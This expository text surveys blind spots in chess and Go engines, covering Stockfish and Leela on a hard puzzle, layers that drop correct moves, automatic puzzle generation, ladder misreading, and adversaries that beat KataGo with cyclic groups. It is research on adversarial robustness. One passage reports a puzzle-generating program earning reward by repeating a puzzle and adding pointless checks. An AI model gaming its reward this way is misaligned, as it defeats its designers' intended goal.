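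By then White has a bishop and a pawn, worth four points, against Black's 13. But White's king has reached f5, and Black's king on h5 can no longer move, so a bishop check will be mate unless Black can block it or capture the bishop. Black delays mate, partly by promoting pawns to knights, because a new knight can guard a square the bishop needs. The whole line takes 15 moves.

Maharaj, Polson and Turk (2021), in *Chess AI*, gave the puzzle to Stockfish 14 and to the version of Leela available at the time. They first tried Stockfish on the original version of the puzzle. After 77 seconds, at a nominal depth of 30 half-moves, it rated White 2.84 pawns behind and did not list the winning move among its top five. After 18 minutes, at depth 39, it had found the move and rated White 3.99 pawns ahead. In the corrected version, it found the forced mate after 24 minutes. Maharaj and colleagues report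 that Stockfish searched nearly 1.9 billion positions to solve the puzzle.

The mate is only 30 half-moves away, but Stockfish found it only after reaching a nominal depth of 37. Stockfish searches moves near the end of its list to less than the nominal depth, and the bishop check probably comes late in the list because other moves leave White with more material.

Leela searched 60 million positions in the corrected version without finding the mate. Maharaj and colleagues calculate that Leela had about 34 times as much computing power for the task as Stockfish, after adjusting for Stockfish's much higher speed on tournament hardware.

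Most of Leela's search went to the wrong first move. It spent 92.5% of the 60 million positions on lines where White's knight takes the pawn on e3, and 7.4% on the winning check at f6. The network's priors for the two moves were 15.8% and 7.4%. (The paper names a third move, promotion to a rook, as Leela's choice. This is hard to square with the other figures, since Leela normally plays the move it has visited most.)

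The low prior for the first move explains only part of the failure. The capture had about twice the prior of the check but got more than twelve times the search, so most of the gap must come from the poor evaluations that the search returned for the check. Leela's main line after the check went wrong two moves later. In that line, White gives both knight checks and then promotes the pawn, without the bishop check that wins. Maharaj and colleagues do not report the prior for the bishop check, so it is unclear whether the policy output or the value output contributed more to that error.

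Once the first move had been played on the board, Leela found the mate after searching 5.5 million positions, while Stockfish needed about 500 million. In its full search from the original position, Leela had already searched about 4.4 million positions after that move, or 7.4% of the total. At the same share, it would have reached 5.5 million after 74 million positions in total, so a slightly longer search might well have solved the puzzle.

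This test used one position and engines from 2021, and it provides little evidence about amateurs. Anyone can check the solution, but several of the world's best players failed to find it.

### Solutions that appear in the network and disappear

Leela's network also rejects much simpler tactics. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied a Leela network with 15 layers and about 95 million parameters, mostly without search. They used the logit lens to find which move the network would choose if its calculation stopped early. This technique cancels the contributions of all layers after a given point and passes the result to the part of the network that produces move probabilities, which gives a policy output for every layer.

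Sandmann and colleagues tested these policies on 10,000 puzzles that Lichess had taken from its users' games. Each puzzle has one clearly winning line, and a policy solves it by choosing every move of that line or by reaching checkmate. The complete network solved 88.6%. In some of the failures, which they call forgotten puzzles, an earlier layer's policy solved the puzzle but the complete network did not. They show the number of forgotten puzzles only in a graph, but their other results imply about 450, roughly 40% of the failures. They also found forgotten puzzles in every other Leela network they checked.

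In one forgotten puzzle, White's queen on f2 and rook on g3 stand on the same diagonal as Black's queen on h4. White wins with Rxg7+, which gives check and opens the diagonal. After Black takes the rook, White's queen takes Black's queen. A club player should find this quickly. The network gave Rxg7+ a probability of more than 80% in layers 10 to 12, then switched to a quiet king move. The table gives the probabilities as percentages.

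| Move | Layer 10 | Layer 11 | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Final output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rxg7+ | 82.7 | 80.1 | 80.7 | 50.8 | 31.6 |
| Kf1 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 6.2 | 30.4 | 53.0 |

The network's value output correctly evaluates the position after either move. It gives White a 99.5% chance of winning after Rxg7+ and a 91.1% chance of losing after Kf1. A search that visited each move once would therefore have value estimates that favor Rxg7+.

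Another puzzle is a mate in two that starts with a queen capture on f1. The capture's probability fell from 88.3% in layer 12 to 5.8% in the final output, and the network retreated the queen instead. Stockfish puts the player almost five pawns behind after the retreat.

To study the pattern, Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 more forgotten puzzles. They chose puzzles that are hard to solve without looking ahead, and kept only those where the network gave each later move of the solution a probability above 50% once the earlier moves had been played. The solution involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of these puzzles. In 68.3%, the network chose a quiet move, with no check or capture.

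### Why the network drops the right move

An intermediate layer can select the right move for a bad reason. In the mate-in-two puzzle, the first layer already gave the capture on f1 a probability of 46%, but so early in the network this may reflect a simple bias toward captures. The same layer gave another 52% to three other queen captures, all of which lose. Sandmann and colleagues therefore checked whether the network was using the later moves of the solution.

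In one check, the researchers cut a single connection in the network's attention, the mechanism by which a transformer passes information between squares. This connection carries information from the destination of the player's second move to the destination of the first. Cutting it lowered the probability of the right move in the mate-in-two puzzle from 5.8% to 1.0%. In 61.6% of the forgotten puzzles, cutting it had a larger effect than cutting all 4,095 other connections in the same group at once. The researchers could also read the player's second move from the network's internal state with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for puzzles that the network solves.

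The network looks ahead in many of these positions, but look-ahead is rarely the only thing favouring the right move. Among puzzles where the tests detected look-ahead and the right move ranked first just before the last layer, cutting the connection removed that move from first place in only 29.9%.

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers are too cautious. To measure caution, they borrowed terms from an old handwritten Stockfish evaluation, such as the safety of the player's king and the strength of the opponent's threats. If c(s) is the score of position s on one of these terms and π(m) is the probability a layer gives to move m, the layer's preference is the average change it would produce:

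$$\sum_m \pi(m)\,\bigl(c(s_m) - c(s)\bigr)$$

where s_m is the position after m. Early and middle layers put more weight on attacking the opponent, and late layers put more on the player's own safety.

They then added a fixed adjustment to the network's internal state at layer 13, which made it give less weight to reducing the opponent's threats. The solve rate on the 10,000 puzzles rose from 88.6% to 92.4%. At the best setting, the network solved 519 puzzles it had previously missed, but it now missed 129 others. With the same adjustment, it solved 71.7% of the larger set of forgotten puzzles. Random adjustments of the same kind had much less effect.

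This is good evidence that caution contributes to the failures, but it does not show that caution is the only cause. The adjustment also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved, so it does more than restore moves that earlier layers had found. It makes the network more aggressive, and in puzzles the aggressive move is usually right. Sandmann and colleagues acknowledge that they have not identified how the network implements the caution. The last layer also makes the network stronger overall. In a tournament between the layers, the policy from the second-to-last layer had an Elo rating of 1,670, and the complete network had 2,268.

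The researchers also tested whether Leela's training might reward the wrong move in such positions. When they ran the search that generates Leela's training targets on the forgotten puzzles, an average of 93.1% of its visits went to the right move. Training would have taught the network the right move if these positions had come up, but they most likely never did. Zahavy and colleagues improved AlphaZero by adding puzzle positions to its training, which fits this explanation.

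The right move was also the most visited in 99.4% of the forgotten puzzles. The complete engine would therefore play nearly all of them correctly with a search of that size, and only the network alone, or the engine with very little search, would get them wrong. In Plaskett's puzzle, however, searching 60 million positions was not enough to find the right move.

### Generating puzzles automatically

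Famous puzzles and players' databases contain a limited number of such positions. Feng, Veeriah and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles*, trained a program to create new ones. They wanted to please human solvers, but the program searches for positions where an engine misses the best move at first, so it can also supply candidate blunders.

The generator is a transformer with 200 million parameters that writes a position as a line of text, one symbol at a time. Feng and colleagues first trained it to imitate 4.4 million Lichess puzzles. They then used reinforcement learning, giving each position a reward of 1 if it passed two tests, 0 if it was legal but failed either test, and −2 if it was illegal.

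The first test requires a unique solution. Stockfish estimates the winning chances w after each move, and the best move a\* must beat every other move by a clear margin:

$$w(a^*) - \max_{a \ne a^*} w(a) \ge 0.5$$

If the solution is a forced mate, no other line may also force mate.

The second test requires the solution to be counter-intuitive. Feng and colleagues compared many statistics from Stockfish and AlphaZero searches with a small set of positions they had sorted by hand. Their final score uses only two of these statistics. Critical depth, the search depth at which Stockfish first picks its final move, has a weight of 0.8. The other statistic, with a weight of 0.1, lowers the score if the solution begins by capturing something valuable.

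Three measures keep the positions realistic. The program loses reward as its choices drift from those of the model that imitated Lichess puzzles. Its training also includes examples from about 100,000 real Lichess puzzles that pass both tests. It gets no reward for a position with more pieces of any type than a player has at the start of a game. This last rule cut the share of its puzzles with extra pieces, such as a second white queen, from more than 30% to about 5%.

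The program also earned rewards without producing good puzzles. In early runs it learned to repeat one successful puzzle, so Feng and colleagues began to reward only positions that differed enough from earlier ones in both the arrangement of pieces and the solution. It also learned to create positions in which the defender has pointless checks, which delay an engine in finding the solution but don't make the idea deeper.

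The table gives the percentage of positions from each source that passed both tests.

| Source | Passed both tests |
|---|---|
| Ordinary positions from Lichess games | 0.03 |
| Generator before reinforcement learning | 0.22 |
| Lichess puzzles | 2.1 |
| Generator after reinforcement learning | 2.5 |

Reinforcement learning raised the yield about elevenfold, to one position in 40. The yield rose because a larger share of positions were counter-intuitive, while the share with a unique solution stayed near 20%.

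Eight strong players then rated ten puzzles from each of several sources on a scale from 0 to 3. For realism, the automatically selected puzzles averaged 2.28, against 2.53 for Lichess puzzles and 2.74 for puzzles from chess books. The ratings varied a lot, but the generated positions were apparently a little less natural than those from real games. The generated puzzles scored higher than the Lichess puzzles for counter-intuitiveness, at 1.98 against 1.70.

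Feng and colleagues also describe a method that modifies existing positions by adding and removing pieces or playing random moves, then keeps the versions that score best. With few rounds and small changes, the resulting puzzles still look much like the ordinary positions they came from. Fluri and colleagues ran a similar genetic search on pawnless boards, but from less natural starting positions.

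### Shallow and deep search

A shallow search and a deep search of the same position often choose different moves. If the deep search rates the shallow search's move much lower than its own, that move is a candidate blunder. The comparison doesn't require altering stones or mirroring boards, so researchers can run it on any collection of games. Feng and colleagues' two tests select positions in a similar way. Stockfish chooses some other move until it reaches the critical depth, and the first test ensures that every other move is much worse, so Stockfish would have blundered with less time.

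The method can find only mistakes that the deep search corrects, so it would have missed Stockfish's error in the tournament fortress. The deep search may also be wrong, so a good candidate still needs a forced line that a person can check.

A position selected this way may be hard for people too. Sacrifices and slow preparatory moves look bad until several moves later, so a shallow search misses them, much as a human player does. Feng and colleagues use shallow search as a stand-in for human intuition. They compared their counter-intuitiveness score with the difficulty ratings that Lichess calculates from users' successes and failures, using about 36,000 puzzles. The correlation was 0.34, so puzzles that take Stockfish longer tend to be harder for people.

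A correlation of 0.34 accounts for only about 12% of the variation in difficulty, so some puzzles could mislead a shallow search and still be easy for people. Those would be the best evidence of a weakness peculiar to machines. Finding them would require selecting puzzles with both a high critical depth and a low human difficulty rating, but Feng and colleagues' reward does not include human difficulty. Lichess already has both kinds of information for puzzles from its users' games. People would have to try solving newly generated positions before those could be rated for human difficulty.

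## Ladders and other misread captures in Go

Go engines that beat professionals have misread ladders, even though *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes the ladder as often the first tactic a beginner learns. By contrast, tactics that fool a chess engine's shallow search are often hard for people too. A ladder leaves the players almost no choice of moves, so anyone can check the result by playing it out.

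### One ladder, move by move

In *How LZ reads out ladders*, xela, an Australian 3 dan amateur, tested Leela Zero on the position below. The diagram shows the bottom left corner, with X for black stones and O for white. The numbers mark the first nine moves of the ladder, and White plays the odd ones.

```
8  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
7  .  .  .  .  .  .  7  .  .
6  .  .  .  .  .  3  6  8  9
5  .  .  X  O  O  2  4  5  .
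4  .  .  X  X  O  X  1  .  .
3  .  .  .  O  X  O  .  .  .
2  .  .  .  X  X  O  .  .  .
1  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
   A  B  C  D  E  F  G  H  J
```

The black stone on F4 starts with two liberties, G4 and F5. White plays G4, threatening to capture the stone, and Black extends to F5. The two connected stones again have two liberties, F6 and G5. White has to play F6, so that the stones still have only two liberties after Black extends to G5. If White played G5 instead, Black would extend to F6 and have three liberties, too many for White to catch the stones this way. The same shape recurs every four moves, one point up and to the right.

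In xela's first test position, White has stones at P17 and R16, near the top right corner. When Black's chain reaches Q15, White plays Q16, leaving the chain with one liberty, at R15. Extending there doesn't help, because the white stone at R16 leaves the chain with one liberty again. White has played 22 moves and Black 21, and White now captures more than 20 stones.

In the second position, the bottom left is the same, but Black has stones at Q16 and R17. When Black reaches Q15, the chain connects to the stone on Q16 and has four liberties. White can no longer catch it, and the white stones along the ladder are weak. For example, a black stone on F7 would threaten to capture both F6 and G7. The stone on Q16, which players call a ladder breaker, is enough to reverse the result even though it is 12 rows above where the ladder starts.

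### Why networks and search both struggle

Most layers of a convolutional network calculate new values for each point from the 3-by-3 square around it, so information travels only one point per layer. Information about the stone on Q16 needs 12 layers, or about six blocks, to reach F4. Large networks have many more layers, but they also have to compute the path of the chase, because a stone a few points to the side of it may not affect the outcome.

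Search can fail on this ladder for a different reason. Reading it to the end takes more than 40 visits on a single line, and wrong evaluations of the unfinished ladder can make the search stop exploring that line too soon.

Both problems appear in xela's tests of seven Leela Zero networks, each with 2,000 visits. White is to move, and G4 is right in the first position but a mistake in the second. The table gives the policy output for G4 in each position, then the number of visits G4 receives when the ladder fails.

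| Network | Policy, ladder works | Policy, ladder fails | Visits, ladder fails | Move chosen, ladder fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No. 45, 5 blocks | 28% | 29% | 239 | C3 |
| No. 57, 5 blocks | 54% | 57% | 494 | C3 |
| No. 91, 6 blocks | 53% | 54% | 494 | C6 |
| No. 116, 10 blocks | 50% | 47% | 1,852 | G4 (wrong) |
| No. 157, 15 blocks | 88% | 93% | 1,983 | G4 (wrong) |
| No. 173, 20 blocks | 78% | 82% | 1,943 | G4 (wrong) |
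| No. 258, 40 blocks | 97% | 3% | 4 | H3 |

Six of the seven networks gave G4 nearly the same policy output whether or not the ladder worked. Networks 57 and 91 still chose correctly in both positions because their searches read the ladder out. Network 45 avoided the mistake only because it had not learned how ladders work. It preferred C3 even when the ladder worked, and still did after a million visits.

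The medium-sized networks did worse than the small ones when the ladder failed. After White's G4, network 116 gave Black's escape a policy output of only 6%, and the search gave it 34 visits. The search followed the ladder for ten black moves, about halfway to the ladder breaker, and stopped there, with the network putting White's winning chances at 79%.

The 40-block network seems to have recognised the broken ladder without reading it. Another participant objected that it might simply have learned that black stones in the top right favour Black, and suggested shifting them one point at a time to see whether its output changed. Some evidence suggests it does more than that. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* traced how Leela Zero's network detects ladder breakers and found that one channel, a set of values covering the whole board, matters far more than any other and appears about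 as early as the one-point-per-layer limit allows. The network therefore has a mechanism specific to ladders, though this doesn't show how reliable it is.

xela's comparison uses only two positions, and the later networks had more training as well as more blocks. It can't show which of the two made the difference.

### ELF OpenGo's mistakes during training

Facebook's ELF OpenGo was an open-source reimplementation of AlphaZero. Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) report in *ELF OpenGo* that an early version won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals. To study the program's ladder play, they collected 100 games with ladders from an online server where Go programs play each other and where they had run that early version. They took the decisive position from each game and added its rotations and reflections, making eight versions of each ladder.

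They then tested networks saved at different stages of a new training run of 1.5 million steps, and recorded how often each one chose a move that left it on the wrong side of the ladder. Ladder play generally improved while the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the network) stayed constant, got worse after each cut in that rate, and then recovered. The network still made these mistakes late in the run, when it was already as strong as the version that had beaten the professionals.

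Increasing the search from 1,600 to 6,400 visits generally reduced the mistakes but did not eliminate them. Tian and colleagues give the rates only in a graph, so it is hard to say how much the extra search helped. Their ladders also all came from one program's games, and other ladders may be easier or harder.

Tian and colleagues suspect that convolutional networks are poorly suited to ladders and memorise particular situations. The errors went in both directions. A participant in xela's thread remembered Leela Zero tending to treat ladders as working and ELF tending to treat them as failing. In another thread, *Elf OpenGo paper released* (2019), the same participant reported that ELF's first public network favoured running from a working ladder in a professional game, but that the second did not after a few thousand visits.

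ELF won all 20 of its games against the professionals despite these mistakes. Its estimated chance of winning sometimes dropped suddenly, which Tian and colleagues attribute to weaknesses such as ladders, but the professionals could not keep the advantage.

### A ladder detector on a frozen network

If convolution is the problem, a network with transformer blocks, which relate distant points directly, should do better. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared two ten-block networks, one with only convolutional blocks and one with seven convolutional blocks and three transformer blocks. Both learned from the same million games by strong amateurs on the Go server Tygem.

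The researchers then froze both networks' parameters and added a small new output to each network. They trained this output to predict whether the stones in a ladder would escape, with a target of 1 for escape and −1 for capture. The training set had 1,655,000 ladder patterns from Tygem games (an appendix says 1,665,000), half of them escapes. Because only the new output was trained, it had to rely mostly on information the frozen network already calculated.

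On 166,500 further patterns, the detector was right 59.15% of the time with the convolutional network and 80.01% with the mixed one. Always answering "escape" would be right about 50% of the time. That comparison makes the convolutional network look slightly worse than it was, because some of the detector's errors were unsure answers, between −0.5 and 0.5, which counted as wrong. A constant "escape" answer would not lose marks this way.

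This is better evidence about network design than the chess fortress studies, because both networks learned from the same games. It supports the suspicion that convolution makes ladders harder to read. The mixed network also played better, winning 60.9% of its games against a group of small KataGo networks, compared with 53.6% for the convolutional one.

Even so, the mixed network's detector failed on one ladder in five. The experiment also doesn't show how often either engine would misplay a ladder, since a network may contain information that it doesn't use to choose moves, and search can correct some errors. Both networks were small and learned from human games, and large networks trained by self-play may differ less.

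### KataGo's ladder inputs

KataGo avoids most of the problem by using ordinary program code to read out the ladders and passing the results to the network along with the stones. According to Wu, three of the 18 input maps of the board mark stones that a ladder can capture now, or could have captured one or two turns earlier. A fourth marks moves that would catch the opponent in a ladder. The original AlphaGo had two inputs of this kind, as a participant in *Deep learning and ladder blindness* points out, but Leela Zero has none.

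A test in xela's thread shows how much ladder inputs can help. White has started the working ladder at G4, and Black replies far away at P15, which breaks it. White should now deal with the stone on F4, which can escape. A later Leela Zero network still preferred a local reply at Q14 after 1.3 million visits, only three of which tested Black's escape. A 15-block KataGo network handled the same position in 252 visits. The engines differ in other ways, but the ladder inputs give KataGo the information that Leela Zero missed.

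When Wu removed all of KataGo's Go-specific inputs and two small rules about passing, KataGo needed about 1.55 times as much training to reach the same strength. Wu did not test the ladder inputs separately.

Wang and colleagues say that the inputs solved KataGo's ladder problem, but a case from 2021 shows that they did not prevent every mistake. In *KataGo Ladder Blindness*, a forum user called sunshower described playing a KataGo network against Leela Zero and finding a position in which KataGo, as Black, relied on a ladder that didn't work. Months later, the highest-rated 40-block network still chose the losing move after more than 500,000 visits, a thousand times the number in KataGo's example settings. An older network, the last from KataGo's previous training run, handled the position correctly.

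Wu replied that the engine was misreading a tactic involving a ladder breaker deep in the sequence, and that this was "not exactly a blind spot". Unlike a blind spot, which would make the engine fail on a whole class of similar positions, a misreading may depend on the details of one line. The ladder inputs describe only ladders already on the board, and this ladder arises several moves later, so the search has to read the moves leading up to it correctly before the inputs can help.

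The evidence that the move loses is fairly good, but it is not proof. It includes the older network's conflicting output, Wu's diagnosis and sunshower's observation that the newer networks detect the problem further into the line. The mistake is also not obvious to people. The first amateur to reply had a picture of the board before the ladder begins, and asked where the ladder was.

sunshower wondered whether further training could introduce new blind spots. One position can't settle that, but ELF's ladder play also got worse at times during training. A newer and stronger network can evidently lose a skill that an older one had. Wu offered to see whether the position would make a useful training example.

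### Liberty counts, openings and mirror play

Wang and colleagues list the known failures of Go engines, drawing largely on discussions with Wu. For each failure, it matters whether it persists when the engine runs a large search, whether an opponent can reliably win by exploiting it, and whether it depends on an exact position or sequence of moves.

Ladder errors can persist through thousands of search visits and can decide a game. Ju and colleagues knew of no established strategy for inducing them, so they had to collect their ladders from human games.

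Engines also sometimes miscount liberties and miss that a player can capture a group on the next move. The known cases involve very large groups in slightly unusual situations that an intermediate player would easily judge correctly. In a comment on *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, Wu describes positions in which Leela Zero fails to recognize that a large group has only one liberty left. Wu suggests that networks learn many rules of thumb that fail in rare cases, rather than a general method of counting. KataGo's inputs therefore mark every stone whose group has one, two or three liberties, but the network still has to work out higher counts.

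Some openings are dangerous because one player must find an unusual move to avoid falling behind. The best-known example is the Flying Dagger, a long and complicated corner sequence. An opponent can aim for such an opening in every game and exploit the same mistake whenever the engine follows the exact sequence. However, the opponent gains only an advantage, which a much stronger engine may well overcome. KataGo's developers added a large collection of these variations to its training, but some other engines still play certain lines badly.

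In mirror Go, a player copies each of the opponent's moves on the opposite side of the board. Engines do not normally train against this, but they have most of the game to find, by chance, a good move that also breaks the symmetry. Copying occasionally wins, but only when the engine finds no such move.

The failure involving cyclic groups is the only one on the list that an opponent can consistently bring about and use to win games, even against a very large search.

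## Cyclic groups and the gift position in Go

A cyclic group is a connected group of stones that forms a closed loop. Engines correctly handle small loops, such as the stones around a single eye, but misjudge large loops that have enemy stones both inside and outside. The diagram shows a simplified example on part of a larger board, with X for black stones and O for white.

```
9  .  O  O  O  O  O  .
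8  O  X  X  X  X  X  O
7  O  X  O  O  O  X  O
6  O  X  O  O  O  X  O
5  O  X  .  O  O  X  O
4  O  X  X  X  X  X  O
3  .  O  O  O  O  O  .
   C  D  E  F  G  H  J
```

Black's 16 stones form a ring around eight white stones, and White's other stones surround the ring. E5 is the last liberty of both the ring and the white stones inside it. If Black plays there, Black captures the eight stones and has ample room for two eyes. If White plays there first, White captures the whole ring.

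In real games, the last chance to save the ring usually comes several moves before the capture, but saving it can be just as simple. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) note that the player with the ring can usually capture the inner stones first, because those stones have few liberties and cannot gain more. They say an amateur would almost always get this right. They did not test amateurs on the positions, but there is some indirect evidence, described below.

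### How KataGo loses a won game

Wang and colleagues exposed the weakness by training an adversary against a KataGo network from June 2022. The adversary won 97% of its games when KataGo used 4,096 visits, but it played poorly against people. Over more than 2,300 games on the online server KGS, it ranked around 17 kyu, a novice's level, so weak amateurs evidently coped with its traps. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and reproduced its method without a computer's help. Pelrine beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits, and won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot then available on KGS. Pelrine even beat that bot after giving it nine free stones at the start.

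Wang and colleagues describe one of the adversary's games. KataGo, playing Black with 1,600 visits, put its winning chances above 90% before move 10. Around move 20, White placed a square of four stones, which looked dead, in one corner area, and Black built a loop around them. White took more than a hundred moves to surround the loop, starting at move 74. Black could have saved the loop with a straightforward move until White's move 189, after which nothing worked. Wang and colleagues think that someone who had played for a few months might have found the saving move.

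In games like this, KataGo typically rates its winning chances above 99% until shortly before the end. The estimate then collapses, often only one move before White captures the ring.

Completing the loop isn't necessarily a mistake. In one of his wins against KataGo at 100,000 visits, Pelrine arranged the stones so that filling the gap in the loop was KataGo's best move. KataGo went wrong later, when it failed to detect that the finished loop was in danger.

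### Up to a billion visits

While the ring is still on the board, the network evaluates the position as winning for the ring's owner. It therefore rates the opponent's surrounding moves as wasted turns, and search gives them few visits. A line's evaluation changes only when the line comes close to the capture.

KataGo still lost 82% of 50 games to the adversary at one million visits per move, and 72% of another 50 at ten million. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a fast home computer, so more search is hardly a practical defense.

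More search helps in many individual positions. Wang and colleagues took ten games that KataGo, playing with 1,600 visits, had lost to an earlier version of the adversary. In each, an expert identified the last position from which KataGo could still have won. With 500,000 visits, KataGo ranked a winning move first in eight of the ten. They then took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with one million visits. With a billion visits for each position, KataGo still chose a losing move in all five.

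The second result looks much worse than the first partly because its five positions were bound to be hard for search, since they came from games in which a million visits had already failed. The adversary had also trained against deeper searches by then and had learned to set traps that were harder to detect. In a sample of 25 of its wins against KataGo at ten million visits, the last chance to prevent the capture came an average of 8.4 moves before it, compared with 6.4 moves in 25 wins from the earlier set.

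### Other engines

Wu set up cyclic positions by hand in Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, another independent reimplementation of AlphaZero. Wu reported that all three misjudged them as badly as KataGo did. People have since used cyclic groups to beat ELF, Leela Zero, Sai and Tencent's program FineArt.

The adversary had less success against engines it had not trained on, winning 6.1% of 132 games against Leela Zero and 3.5% of 142 against ELF. It planned its moves as if KataGo were the opponent, so it often mispredicted the other engines' replies. These figures measure how often the adversary could bring about a cyclic position and exploit it, so they would badly understate how often the engines misjudge such a position once it is on the board.

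lightvector and RobertJasiek, in *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, a forum thread, argued about what the engines have in common. lightvector, which is Wu's username, wrote that some engines are harder to lure into these positions but that all share the same wrong idea of when groups live and die. RobertJasiek replied that nobody had taken the networks apart, so any account of what they had learned was guesswork. That was a fair objection to the explanation, but there are ways to test whether the loop itself causes the error.

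### Breaking the loop

Suppose a white stone replaces the black one on D8 in the diagram. Black's remaining 15 stones are still connected around the other side, and E5 is still their last liberty. The white stones inside are still shut in, because E7 touches D8 only diagonally. The only important difference is that the black stones no longer form a loop.

Wu edited many of the adversary's positions in this way. KataGo consistently misjudged the versions with a loop and judged the others correctly, even when the inner stones remained surrounded. It didn't matter whether the group's liberties were mostly inside or outside the loop. This is strong evidence that KataGo's error comes from the loop and not from a general difficulty with surrounded stones.

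Wang and colleagues used similar pairs of positions to compare the network's activations, the intermediate numbers it calculates on the way to its outputs. One pair was artificial, one came from a human game against KataGo, and one was based on a game by the adversary. In each pair, they moved or recoloured a stone or two to open or close the loop without changing the best moves or the fate of the groups.

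Two or three of the 256 channels in layer 26 changed across the entire board when the loop closed. No earlier layer showed a comparable change. The effect was weaker in the pair where the loop was safe anyway. In a fourth pair, where the loop was broken in both versions, moving a stone had no such effect.

Wang and colleagues also compared this network with a later one trained on cyclic positions, and the same channels stood out. The training evidently changed how the network responds to loops. The experiment shows where the network reacts to a loop, but not what it calculates there. The researchers did not alter the channels to see whether KataGo's evaluation would change, and they caution that the error may start earlier in the network.

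### The developer's explanation

Wu has suggested that the network may count some of a cyclic group's liberties more than once. Information in a convolutional network moves only one point per layer, so a natural way to count liberties is to add each stone's own to the total from its neighbour on one side and pass the result to its neighbour on the other. This gives the right answer if the group branches like a tree, but in a loop the totals can keep going round, so that the same liberties are counted two or three times.

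In the diagram, a running count of liberties that starts at D5 returns there after 16 steps around the ring. A 40-block network has about 80 layers, enough for the count to go around five times. The network could therefore count the same liberties repeatedly and treat a ring with a handful of liberties as if it had dozens.

Counting correctly around a loop would take a more complicated method, and Wu argues that ordinary self-play puts little pressure on the network to learn one. Wu estimates that large loops whose stones aren't already safe for some other reason occur in fewer than 0.1% of games. A notable case occurs in professional tournaments only every few years and tends to make the Go news.

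This account remains a conjecture, though Wu was more than 70% confident that it is broadly right. The experiments on broken loops fit it well, but they would also fit other faulty methods that fail on loops, and nobody in these studies has found the count inside the network. The results of adding more loops to KataGo's training separately support the argument about scarce data.

### Training from cyclic positions

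Since December 2022, a small share of KataGo's self-play games has started from positions that already contain a cyclic group. Wu spent hours preparing the first set by hand from the adversary's games. It included versions of the same group with different numbers of liberties. Other positions contained eyes that look false but are real. The opponent could normally destroy such an eye by cutting off some of the surrounding stones, but here the loop connects those stones from the other side.

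At first, about 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games began from these positions. The share later grew to a few tenths of a percent as players submitted positions with new kinds of cyclic group. KataGo learns from these games as it does from any other self-play game. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* describes an earlier use of the method, in which KataGo practised on a famous problem without being given the moves or evaluations that people believed to be correct.

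After two months, Wu saw dramatic changes in the network's policy and value outputs on many cyclic positions, and the outputs were still improving. Wu reasoned that if such a small amount of training on these positions had so much effect, unsafe loops must have been far rarer still in ordinary self-play. By May 2023, KataGo won all 400 of its games against the original adversary at 1,600 visits.

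The network had not learned to handle cyclic groups in general. When Wang and colleagues trained their adversary further, it began to win again, still with cyclic groups. In one of these games, the cyclic group was in the middle of one side instead of in the corner. Tseng and colleagues then attacked two later networks. For each network, the table shows the win rate of the best cyclic adversary trained against it.

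| KataGo network | Training with cyclic positions | Adversary's wins at 4,096 visits | Adversary's wins with deeper search |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | None | 97% | 72% at 10 million |
| May 2023 | 5 months | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 |
| December 2023 | 1 year | 65% | 27% at 65,536 |
| May 2024 | 1.4 years | 75% | 56% at 65,536 |

Each row of the table has a different adversary, and some had much more training than others, so KataGo's apparent decline after May 2023 may be due to stronger adversaries. The adversary in the last row also won 35% of its games against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits, more than the adversary that had trained against that network. It is safe to conclude that more than a year of training KataGo this way had not removed the weakness.

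Each repair worked well against the attack it targeted. In February 2024, Wu added positions from the adversary in the December 2023 row. By May, that adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had dropped from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then retrained an older adversary, which learned to build a larger, oblong ring and won 56% of its games at 65,536 visits. Pelrine copied this ring without computer help and beat the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits on the third attempt.

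The rings are much the same to a person, and anyone who can handle one can handle the others. But KataGo seems to have learned about particular kinds of ring, much as AlphaZero learned about particular fortresses. A single adversary also tends to settle on one kind, so a set of positions drawn from its games leaves out many others.

### Repeated training and a transformer

Tseng and colleagues tried two stronger remedies. In one, they alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the current adversary and the rest against itself. In each round, it quickly learned to win more than 95% of its games against that adversary at 256 visits. But the last adversary, trained against the finished network, won 59% of its games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536.

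They also trained a new adversary that had not taken part in the nine rounds. It won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, so the network had gained some protection with more search. The ring in this adversary's attack contained bamboo joints, each made of two pairs of stones with a gap between them. A bamboo joint is normally reliable, because if the opponent plays at one point in the gap, the owner connects at the other. Here the connecting move filled one of the ring's last liberties, and the adversary captured the whole ring on the next move.

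Finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them. More rounds might have covered more kinds of ring but would have been slow. The training also slightly reduced KataGo's ordinary strength, by about 107 Elo points at 4,096 visits.

The other remedy, a transformer, tested part of Wu's explanation. If the fault comes from passing information from neighbour to neighbour, a transformer might avoid it. Wu had said beforehand that it might or might not. Tseng and colleagues trained a 16-layer transformer by self-play and estimated that it reached the level of the best human players at 32,768 visits.

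Playing at 65,536 visits, the transformer lost 78% of its games to a cyclic adversary trained against it. Even the adversary built to beat the 2022 version of KataGo won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits. Pelrine also beat the transformer with a cyclic group, and found it easier to beat than the December 2023 version of KataGo.

One of the clearest examples is on an 11 by 11 board. Black was winning, but the transformer with 512 visits gave White an average winning chance of 79.9%. After the researchers swapped one stone to break the loop, the figure fell to 1.7%. A moderate search was enough to fix the mistake here. At 2,048 visits, the transformer put White's chances in the original position at 6.5%.

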